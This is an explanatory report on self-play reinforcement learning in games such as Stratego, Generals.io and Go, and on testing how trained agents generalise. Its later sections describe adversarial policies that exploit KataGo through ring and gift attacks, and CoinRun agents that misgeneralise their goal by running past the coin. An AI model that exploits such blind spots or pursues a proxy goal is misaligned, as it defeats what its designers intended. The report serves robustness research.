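When a game's rules are known exactly, its simulator has no omissions or errors apart from programming mistakes. The agent still has to find a strong strategy and practise against enough kinds of opponent that the strategy also works against new ones. Experiments with these games therefore measure what exploration and outcome feedback can achieve when the simulator is complete and accurate.

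Programmers can check such a simulator thoroughly. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested theirs by replaying 10,000 ranked games of Generals.io, an online war game. The simulated board matched the game's own engine in every cell on every turn. Minor rules need the same care. Competitive Stratego forbids a player from repeatedly chasing an enemy piece through the same positions, and an agent trained without this rule might learn to avoid defeat by chasing forever. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, enforced the rule with code that tracks each game's history.

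### Self-play and its tendency to go in circles

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, without using human games. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Before each move, the program searches ahead, using the network to decide which lines to follow. The network then learns to give higher probabilities to the moves the search preferred and to predict the game's actual result. A better network improves the search, which produces better training data. AlphaZero surpassed the best chess engines after only a few hours of self-play, according to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026).

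In chess and Go, both players see everything, so the best move depends only on the position. When players hide information, the best move also depends on what the opponent expects, and self-play can cycle through the same strategies, with each player improving against the current opponent but not becoming harder to beat. Suppose a defender hides a flag on the left or the right, and an attacker can strike only one side. If the defender usually chooses the left, the attacker learns to strike left. The defender then learns to choose the right, the attacker follows, and eventually both return to their original strategies.

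The defender can break this cycle by choosing at random which side to guard, in the right proportions. If both sides are equally easy to attack, the defender guards each one half the time. When the attacker also splits its strikes evenly, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, used a league of opponents to deal with this problem. Straka and colleagues describe the league as a pool of main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The main agents, which were meant to become the strongest players, trained against opponents from the whole league, including frozen earlier versions of themselves, so a main agent that forgot how to counter an old strategy would soon face it again. The main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current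 main agents, and the league exploiters looked for them in the league as a whole.

AlphaStar also began by imitating recorded human games, because an agent that chooses StarCraft actions at random is very unlikely to find a workable plan. Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2019 that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official ladder.

DeepMind took another approach in 2022 with DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag, and a piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights. A program can consider all 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker, but Stratego's pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, too many to consider each one.

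DeepNash learned to play Stratego without data from human games or a league of training opponents. Its training penalised departures from a reference policy, which reduced cycling between strategies until the policy stabilised. That policy then became the new reference, and the process repeated. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, an online Stratego platform.

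Sokota and colleagues give reasons to discount that ranking. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. It was clearly an expert player, but the best humans were still better.

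### Two networks and a penalty for predictable play

Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program, Ataraxos, starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. One neural network arranges the pieces before the game, filling one square at a time based on the pieces it has already placed. A second network chooses the moves. It takes the board as input and outputs a probability for each legal move and a forecast of a win, a loss or a draw. Its games start from the first network's arrangements, and both networks learn from the results.

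Sokota and colleagues kept the networks separate because the two tasks needed different designs and training settings, including different ways of assigning credit. The set-up network learned best from the final result alone, while the move network learned from a mix of the final result and its own value estimates during the game.

In one test, Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned set-ups with random ones, and the agent's progress levelled off. Random set-ups are weak, and they also trained the move network for the wrong arrangements of hidden pieces. The simulator was exact and allowed every sensible arrangement, but training hardly ever produced one.

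The training objective also discourages predictable play, a technique known as regularisation. For set-ups, it rewards randomness directly. For moves, it penalises departures from a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then picks one of that piece's legal moves at random. If this random policy gives two moves the same probability, the best compromise between winning and avoiding the penalty is

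odds of A over B = e^((value of A − value of B) / penalty strength)

Suppose A is worth 0.55 and B is worth 0.50. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the agent should play A in about 52% of the cases where it chooses one of the two. This rises to 73% with a strength of 0.05 and to more than 99% with 0.01. A stronger penalty therefore makes the agent try moves that look slightly worse more often. The penalty also damps the circling, because it draws both players back towards varied play whenever they favour one move too heavily.

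A strong penalty has to fade eventually because the best mixture is rarely even. Suppose the flag is better protected on the left, so an attacker who correctly strikes left wins only half the time, while one who correctly strikes right always wins. The defender should then hide the flag on the left two-thirds of the time, which limits the attacker to a one-in-three chance of winning on either side. If a permanent penalty kept the defender at an even split, the attacker could always strike right and win half the games.

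Sokota and colleagues gradually weakened the penalty during training and made the policy updates smaller as the agent got stronger. The agent's play stayed underdeveloped when they weakened the penalty too slowly. When they weakened it too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but its play lost variety. It then had little capacity to learn and was often easy to exploit.

### Training on the moves that mattered

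Most moves in a long game barely affect the result, so training on all of them wastes computing time. For each move, Sokota and colleagues estimated the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the move turned out than the agent expected. They trained the move network only on moves with large positive or negative advantages, so it learned from blunders as well as good moves. In the final run, the agent trained on about 50 billion examples out of 208 billion steps of play.

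This filter cut the time for each round of training by a factor of about 2.5. The agent also learned more from each step of play and ended up stronger, a result that Sokota and colleagues say needs further study.

Straka and colleagues borrowed the filter for Generals.io and compared it with ordinary training more systematically, with five runs per setting. They measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. After 24 hours, the filtered runs were 150 to 250 points ahead of the unfiltered ones. Their lead came from fitting more games into the same time. Unlike Ataraxos, they learned no more from each turn of play. Straka and colleagues explain that the outcome is already decided in many positions, so training on them teaches the agent almost nothing.

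### Guessing the hidden pieces

After self-play training, Sokota and colleagues trained a third network, the belief network, to estimate the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned from games played by the final version of Ataraxos, where the simulator could supply the true types for every position.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to propose possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. For each move under consideration, it then plays out short continuations from these arrangements, with the move network choosing for both sides. It stops each one after at most 40 moves and averages the network's forecasts of the result. It then raises the probability of the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities. The version that played in the matches used 1,000 continuations and took about 1.26 seconds per move.

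Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of the search contributed:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with a cruder guess at the hidden pieces | 2148 |
| Search without a penalty for leaving the move network's policy | 1733 |

The cruder guess was that the opponent had been playing at random. Searching with it still beat not searching, but the gain was less than half that of the full search.

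The last row shows a search exploiting its simulator in a game with exact rules. The simulator also includes the opponent's behaviour, which the rules don't determine. The continuations follow the rules of Stratego, but both sides in them play like the move network. Without the penalty, the search chose moves that exploited that network's peculiarities and failed against other opponents. By the usual Elo formula, this version would score only about 11% against the move network playing without search, though Sokota and colleagues caution that Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego.

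Better search has also helped in another game with hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report that their program Obscuro introduces advances in search and is the first to play Fog of War chess at a superhuman level.

### What Ataraxos achieved, and at what cost

Sokota and colleagues' final self-play run consisted of 163 million finished games and took one week on 16 H100s, which are high-end processors for training neural networks. Their simulator can update about 10 million board positions per second on one H100. The belief network took another four days on four H100s. At 2025 prices, the whole run would cost less than $8,000, not counting the trial runs used to settle the design.

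Training DeepNash would cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based partly on one of its creators' recollection of how long the training took. DeepNash played about 5.5 billion games, more than 30 times as many as Ataraxos. Ataraxos's faster simulator therefore can't explain the whole difference in cost, because Ataraxos also learned much more from each game.

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so if he had found a weakness, he could have used it in every later game.

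If the games had been independent and the players equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games were not really independent, because Niemeijer could learn from each one, but that advantage makes the result more impressive. A single opponent represents only a small part of how people play, but Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 World Championship.

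Players noticed that Ataraxos often put its flag in a back corner, which humans consider hard to defend, and that it tried some bluffs humans consider too risky. It used other bluffs less often than humans do. An agent trained mainly to imitate experts would probably not have picked up these habits.

Niemeijer did better in Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The move network alone beat him 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. In a second series, Ataraxos used the full search and won 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though the first series had given him 50 games to study a very similar opponent.

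### Generals.io without the extra machinery

The Generals.io agent tests how much of AlphaStar's methods a strategy game needs. Each player starts with one base, the general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Players build armies, take territory and try to capture each other's general, but they see only their own cells and adjacent ones. A scoreboard shows each player's total land and army, so a player can partly infer what the opponent is doing out of sight. Both players move simultaneously every half second.

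An earlier agent by Straka and Schmid learned by imitating expert games, then trained with step-by-step rewards and a small population of opponents. It reached the top 25 on the one-against-one ladder. Straka and colleagues used none of these methods for their new agent. The new agent started from random play, always trained against its current self, and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Games lasted about 730 turns on average. Straka and colleagues kept a bonus for varied play, for much the same reasons as in Stratego.

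The new agent depended on a much faster simulator. It ran about 78 times as fast as the earlier one on the same computer, and reached 42.8 million turns per second on a single graphics processor, about 4,900 times the earlier simulator's peak. Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports a 10,000-fold speed-up and a total of 260 billion training steps. If each step is one turn, playing them would have taken about 11 months on the earlier simulator and under two hours on the new one. Training took seven days on four processors, so most of that time probably went into running and updating the neural network.

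The agent then played on the public ladder for two months and finished first in all ten weekly standings. The ladder had more than 5,000 players, according to an abstract that Straka and Schmid published under the same title for a 2026 machine-learning conference. The agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It beat the player whom the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, and the other top human by 32 to 18. The second record is weaker evidence because the lower confidence limit on the agent's win rate against that player is 51%. The university's page gives an earlier combined score of 199 to 70.

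It also beat the earlier agent in 22 of 23 games, and lost the other because of a connection failure. So a learner can reach the top of this game without imitation, shaped rewards or a population of opponents. But the three techniques could still help. Straka and colleagues ran a controlled comparison only for shaped rewards, and agents that received them were 150 Elo points ahead after 24 hours and 90 ahead after 48. The researchers suspect the lead would keep shrinking with more training, and the final agent trained on roughly ten times as much play as the agents in this comparison. A team that couldn't run so many games might still be better off with shaped rewards.

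The agent may also have kept some of the benefits of a league with less computation. The version on the ladder used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. The averaged network was stronger than the latest network in every comparison after the early rounds, by a mean of 65 Elo points and by 32 in the last comparison. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging retains skill against opponents that the current policy no longer meets. Sokota and colleagues also averaged parameters and found that this made performance vary less between runs.

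In tests by Rudolph and colleagues on standard benchmarks, a well-tuned general-purpose learning method matched or beat specialised methods grounded in game theory, according to Straka and colleagues. Researchers had long assumed that the game-theoretic methods would clearly win in games with hidden information, MIT News reported in a June 2026 article on the work. Results from Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent suggest that the finding also holds in much larger games.

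### Starting near the goal and returning to saved states

Even this agent couldn't learn the full game directly. In an official game, the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general. It gets almost no wins to learn from, much like the agent in the earlier task with 20 two-way choices.

Straka and colleagues solved this by having the agent practise endgames first. Training began with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart, where even aimless play sometimes ends in a capture. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent, they increased the distance, until it reached 17 to 28 steps.

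The first stages deliberately broke the official rules, which was possible because the simulator let the designers place the generals anywhere. The designers also had to know that distance made the game hard to learn. The agent therefore relied on some human knowledge of the game even without shaped rewards, although it needed far less than an agent that copies experts.

Go-Explore uses a simulator's flexibility differently, by saving states and returning to them. Ecoffet and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and presented an extended version in a 2021 paper, *First return, then explore*. They tested it on old Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb ladders and avoid deadly obstacles to fetch a key before earning any points. Several well-known learning programs had scored close to zero on that game.

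Go-Explore keeps an archive of places that the agent has reached. It shrinks each screen image to a coarse picture and treats situations with the same picture as one place. The algorithm repeatedly picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has seldom visited, restores the simulator to the saved state, and tries random actions from there. It adds any new place to the archive without needing to know whether the choices that led there were correct, and it replaces the saved route to a known place when it finds a better one.

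Restoring a saved state prevents two kinds of failure. First, an agent may explore part of a promising area, wander off and never come back. The archive keeps the saved state, so the agent can resume where it left off. Second, random exploration can stop the agent from getting back. If a place is 100 precise steps away and the agent has a 5% chance at each step of taking a random action that ruins the attempt, it will get there only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). If it can restore the saved state, it gets there every time and can do all its exploring beyond that point.

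The recorded route may work only if the game unfolds exactly the same way again. A second phase of Go-Explore therefore trains a policy to achieve the same results despite small random disturbances. Go-Explore uses saved states to find a solution, but the trained policy can then be used where restoring a state is impossible.

Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to travel back to the archived places instead of restoring them. It doesn't need a simulator that can be reset, but the agent has to use some of its practice on every return journey. Even this version couldn't take a firm back to last January's market, because no sequence of actions leads back to it.

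A saved state is also less useful when an opponent hides information. In a maze, the best way forward from a room doesn't depend on how the agent got there. In Stratego, an opponent's earlier moves are evidence about its hidden pieces, so practising from a saved board with an unlikely arrangement of those pieces could teach the agent to expect the wrong ones. Ataraxos also resets its simulator to the middle of a game when it searches, but its belief network first generates arrangements that fit the play so far.

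### What exact rules leave untested

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent show that outcome feedback can be enough to learn long, deceptive strategies from scratch, at least when the rules are fixed and games take little compute to simulate. Neither agent had to be told which positions were good, but the designers had to work out how to keep play varied and, in Generals.io, how to make the first wins possible.

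Both results come from two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a symmetric game of this kind, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, including types the agent never met in training. This helps explain how Ataraxos could be prepared for Niemeijer by playing against copies of itself. But neither team proved that its agent was close to an equilibrium, and Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes how people have beaten strong Go programs with tactics that would fail against a newcomer.

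Markets and alliances usually involve more than two parties, who can all gain or all lose, so the equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply. The Generals.io simulator supports team games and free-for-alls, but Straka and colleagues trained agents only for one-on-one games. Sokota and colleagues also applied their method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and two copies of the program reached a perfect score in about 78% of games. Since both partners came from the same training, the result doesn't show how well the program would cooperate with people.

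Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems where "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Their experiments support the claim about speed more directly than the one about accuracy. They report how playing strength changed with more training and deeper search, but every version trained under the correct rules, so they didn't measure how quickly a strategy gets worse as the simulator becomes less accurate. Researchers could measure this in Stratego by training Ataraxos without the chasing rule and then testing it in games that enforce it.

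## Tests of trained agents in situations they had not met

A simulator with exact rules can produce every legal position, but training visits only a tiny fraction of them. A policy's performance in the rest depends on how well its neural network generalises from the positions seen in training. Ordinary matches are a weak test of this because strong opponents mostly steer towards similar positions. Researchers therefore look for unfamiliar situations, some by training an opponent to find them and others by changing the environment between training and testing.

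### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo's best network and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It searched ahead before each move, as KataGo does, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

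An untrained adversary would lose every game against a strong version of KataGo and would have no wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold.

The first weakness Wang and colleagues found in KataGo concerned the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules KataGo trained under then score the board as it stands. When it played without search, KataGo would pass while a few hopeless enemy stones were still in its territory, and so it lost the territory and the game. The adversary won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then repeated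 the attack on the repaired program and found a much more serious weakness.

In Go, touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large group that forms a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a game in which the adversary starts to encircle the group at move 74, using stones that seemed dead, and takes more than 100 moves to finish. For most of such a game, KataGo predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and this confidence often collapses only one move before the capture.

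KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before choosing a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits already make it much stronger than the best humans. These are the adversary's results against the version without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
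| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are uncertain by roughly 10 to 12 points either way. More search clearly helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so searching that much is not a practical defence.

The adversary is bad at Go in general. Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points in the two games listed in *Human games*. An equilibrium player would at least break even against any opponent. Since KataGo loses to this adversary, it must be far from equilibrium, even though it beats professionals.

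People can use the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help against the strongest bot on the Go server KGS, which ran a version of KataGo. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the other, Pelrine captured the ring but lost because the bot had enough points elsewhere. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, and a professional given that lead would almost never lose.

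The strategy also works against programs that the adversary never trained on, and a person who understood it used it more successfully against one of them than the adversary that discovered it. Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program. The adversary, which still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero.

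### Why self-play left the weakness in place

David Wu, KataGo's developer, attributed the weakness to gaps in self-play in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about later attempts to repair the program. He wrote that fights between large groups take an enormous number of forms. Self-play explores the ordinary ones reasonably well, but ring-shaped groups seldom arise, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough.

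Self-play can also preserve a network's mistake because both players use the same network. If it gives a doomed ring a value of 0.99, the ring's owner has no reason to defend it and the opponent has no reason to try to capture it. The owner then wins, as predicted, which reinforces the wrong value. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. This remains a hypothesis because they did not train a comparable Go program by another method.

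Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem too. If a vulnerable ring arises in one normal game in a million, a test of 10,000 games would have about a 1% chance of containing one. An opponent who knows the trick can produce a ring in nearly every game. Against such an opponent, the constant κ from the theory of coverage, which is the ratio of how often a situation occurs in use to how often it occurs in the data, would be close to a million.

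### Attempts to repair the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack already under way. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move with a slightly different ring.

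Tseng and colleagues tested the same defence a year later. By then it had been running for longer, and the developers had raised the share of prepared games to a few tenths of a percent. A new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, this time with a larger, oblong ring.

Another attack, called the gift attack, does not need a ring of stones. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. The adversary won 91% of games with this attack against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits.

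KataGo's simulator had enforced that rule throughout training, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Wu points out that the rule's exact form makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions and that the same shape is usually harmless. When he changed the rule in these positions, the network's forecasts stayed the same. The network had apparently not learned to use that input because it made too little difference during training.

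Tseng and colleagues next tried to defend KataGo through an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final program could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary, which it had not yet trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary that had never trained against the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. The arms race had therefore made the program harder to exploit when it searched deeply.

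Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so convolution was not the cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would help.

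Each of these defences increased the computing needed for an attack, and defending against one known attack took little computing. The difficulty is the number of variants. Rings differ in size, in the empty space they enclose, in the state of the stones inside and in their contact with other groups. Ten such features with two options each would give 1,024 combinations, and an adversary that has found one winning combination has no reason to look for another. In the nine-round arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Reducing the computing needed to find attacks would therefore help the defenders, because KataGo could then practise against many more variants.

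The weakness may well have outlasted these experiments. In August 2026, the KataGo project switched its self-play training to transformers, which it describes as stronger and more efficient, but the earlier experiment gives no reason to expect that transformers alone will remove the weakness. The same month, the Chinese champion Ke Jie claimed in a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim is anecdotal, but it closely matches what Pelrine did.

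KataGo is still very hard to beat with ordinary strong play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of winning consistently even with those stones. Pelrine had beaten a bot built on an earlier KataGo after giving it nine stones. The two networks differ, but the contrast shows that a program's strength in normal games poorly predicts how it will do against someone who has found a gap in its training.

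### Taking actions away

Ring attacks stay within the rules that KataGo trained under. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested a harsher change, in which an adversary removes some of a self-play agent's usual actions. A trading firm might face something similar if its main supplier suddenly stopped delivering.

The experiments covered seven games and other environments and five learning algorithms. In versions of Leduc, a very small form of poker, an adversary that chose which actions to remove did 2.2 times as much harm as random removal when the game had 50 possible situations, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The adversary did the most harm by targeting decisions that come up often and matter strategically. The agents did not recover with longer training.

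Even a perfect player may do worse with fewer options, so the results are better evidence of where a strategy is fragile than of how badly it was trained. The largest Leduc game had only 5,531 situations, whereas Go has roughly 10¹⁷², so the damage may not keep growing with complexity. Still, the results suggest that counting the alternatives in a plan is a poor check on its robustness, since one option at a critical point can matter more than many elsewhere.

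### New levels of the same game

Go always starts from the same empty board, but many other tasks start differently each time. An agent that has practised on only a few starting situations may memorise what to do in each. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) presented Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that can test for this. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others.

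*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard protocol. The agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy mode, and on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard mode. Researchers then test it on levels drawn from all those the generator can produce. Widely used algorithms did noticeably worse on the test levels than on the training levels in all 16 games.

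The small number of levels and the amount of practice on each help explain the gap. The agent gets an average of 125,000 steps per level in the easy mode and 400,000 in the hard mode. Eight yes-or-no features of the opening screen allow 256 combinations, which is enough to tell 200 levels apart. A network could therefore recognise each level and replay a route that worked there, without learning much about avoiding obstacles in general. As long as the levels stay the same, outcome feedback rewards the memorised route and the general skill equally.

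Memorising gets harder as the number of levels grows. If a designer spreads 200 million steps over 100,000 levels, each level gets only 2,000 steps, and a skill that works on many levels earns reward far more often than a route that works on one. A million simulated years of the same market are therefore less useful to a planner than they might seem. A retailer who wants an agent to handle unfamiliar towns should train it on many towns and test it on others.

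Even a perfect score on new Procgen levels is limited evidence that an agent can handle unfamiliar situations, because the same generator produces the training and test levels. Both sets share any patterns the designers built into the generator, so an agent can learn to depend on a pattern that holds in every test level.

### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. For the test, they moved it to random places that the agent could reach.

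The trained agents could still run, jump and avoid enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong target. They found the same behaviour in a maze game, where an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going there after they moved the cheese.

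KataGo loses its rings of stones because it misjudges the position, whereas the CoinRun agent has all the skills the task needs. During training, "collect the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" always earned the same 10 points, so the reward did not favour the first over the second. This is the earlier problem of two worlds that look the same in training, except that here the simulator could easily have included levels where the two behaviours earned different rewards.

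A simple score can hide the failure. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the test with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved, but a program that only moves or jumps to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Training on so many levels did not prevent the failure, because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

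Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. The larger the share of these levels, the less often the agents ignored the coin. Even a small share provides a training signal. If the coin is placed at random in 2% of 100,000 levels, and running right picks it up by accident in 55.5% of those, an agent that only runs right will miss about 890 coins. It loses less than 1% of its total reward, but the losses all push training toward pursuing the coin.

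Training coins don't have to cover every possible position for an agent to learn to pursue them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins placed evenly across the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent also collected coins anywhere else in the level. Small shifts near the end were enough for the agent to distinguish the coin from the wall behind it, and once it pursued the coin, it could use the same skills everywhere.

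This result is much better than the one KataGo's developers got from their prepared positions, probably because the CoinRun agent had less left to learn. It could already reach objects, and the coin is easy to see. KataGo had to learn to judge a huge family of complicated fights, and it then faced an opponent that searched for fights it still misjudged. A little variation in training can correct the goal of a policy that already has the right skills, but it can't teach skills that take a lot of practice.

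In business simulators, two goals can easily coincide during training. If costs stay fixed in every simulated year, profit and revenue rise together, and an agent rewarded for profit may learn to pursue revenue instead. The mistake becomes visible only when costs rise. Varying costs in a few of the training years could prevent it, but only if someone notices that profit and revenue have always moved together.

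*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* proposes a different remedy, an algorithm called ACE. After normal training, the ACE agent continued to learn in levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards there, and the paper reports that it then pursued the coin. This method is useful when a company can observe new conditions before it has results from them. However, the test is easier than the original one because the agent sees the change before its performance is measured.

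### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation makes this kind of variation systematic, and engineers often use it for robots and vehicles. The designer lists the settings that might differ in the real world and gives each a range. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for every setting. The agent acts without access to these values and is updated as usual. Since the settings may differ between episodes, the agent learns to maximise its average reward across the combinations drawn.

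Braking is a convenient example because we can calculate stopping distances. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car with a grip of 0.8, typical of a dry road, needs about 12 metres to stop. With a grip of 0.4 on a wet road, it needs about 25 metres. A policy trained only with a grip of 0.8 can learn to start braking 12 metres before a junction, but on the wet road the car will then stop about 12 metres past the line.

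If the simulator now draws the grip from between 0.4 and 0.8, and penalises entering the junction far more than arriving late, a policy that can't detect the grip will learn to brake 25 metres ahead every time. This is safe throughout the range but needlessly slow on dry roads. A policy with memory can do better by touching the brakes early, measuring how quickly the car slows down, and choosing the right distance for that road.

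Neither policy is prepared for ice. At a grip of 0.1 the car needs 98 metres to stop, and braking that early was never worthwhile in training. The policy with memory might still detect that the road is unusually slippery, but it has learned to respond only to roads within its training range. If the designer widened that range to include ice, the policy without memory would brake 98 metres before every junction. Adding variation to training therefore has a drawback, mainly for policies that can't detect the current road conditions.

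Qian and colleagues found that randomisation improved performance in small grid games. Their results support using it for the kinds of differences the designer chose to vary, but can't show how it performs when the real world differs from the simulator in other ways.

### Generating worlds at the edge of the agent's ability

Random draws waste practice on worlds that the agent has already mastered or can't yet handle. The obvious alternative is to train a second program to build worlds in which the agent fails, but that program would soon produce mazes without exits and markets without customers. Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED in 2020 to avoid this. It trains a world generator together with two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. In each round, the generator builds a world, both agents attempt it, and the generator receives

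generator's reward = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The protagonist is the agent being trained. The antagonist learns to score well in the same worlds, which shows what score is possible there. The generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. The reward is therefore 0 for a maze without an exit, where both agents score 0, and for an easy maze, where both score 1. If the antagonist solves a maze 80% of the time and the protagonist 30%, the reward is 0.5. This rewards the generator for producing worlds that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet. As the protagonist improves in those worlds, the reward falls, and the generator has to produce different ones to raise it again.

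Researchers call the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score regret. In the delivery company's choice between a safe road worth 0.8 and a ford worth 0.9 when dry and 0.4 when flooded, the agent's regret is the same in both worlds if it takes the ford with probability 0.2. If the agent takes the ford more often, the generator gets a higher reward by producing floods, and if the agent takes it less often, the generator gets a higher reward by keeping the ford dry. The two therefore settle at 0.2, which minimizes the agent's largest possible regret.

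Under domain randomisation with equal odds, the ford would be worth less than the road on average, so the agent would never take it. The generator instead ends up flooding the ford in 20% of episodes, because at that rate the two routes are worth the same to the protagonist. This rate is unrelated to how often the river actually floods. A company with good weather records would do better to use them, and minimising regret makes more sense when it has no idea of the odds.

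In practice, the antagonist's score is only an estimate of the best possible score. If a maze has a solution but neither agent can find it, the estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no reward for producing that maze again. The protagonist and antagonist can therefore share a weakness, as KataGo's two sides did in self-play. Several later methods use no trained generator. They draw worlds at random or make small changes to earlier ones, and replay those in which the agent seems able to improve most.

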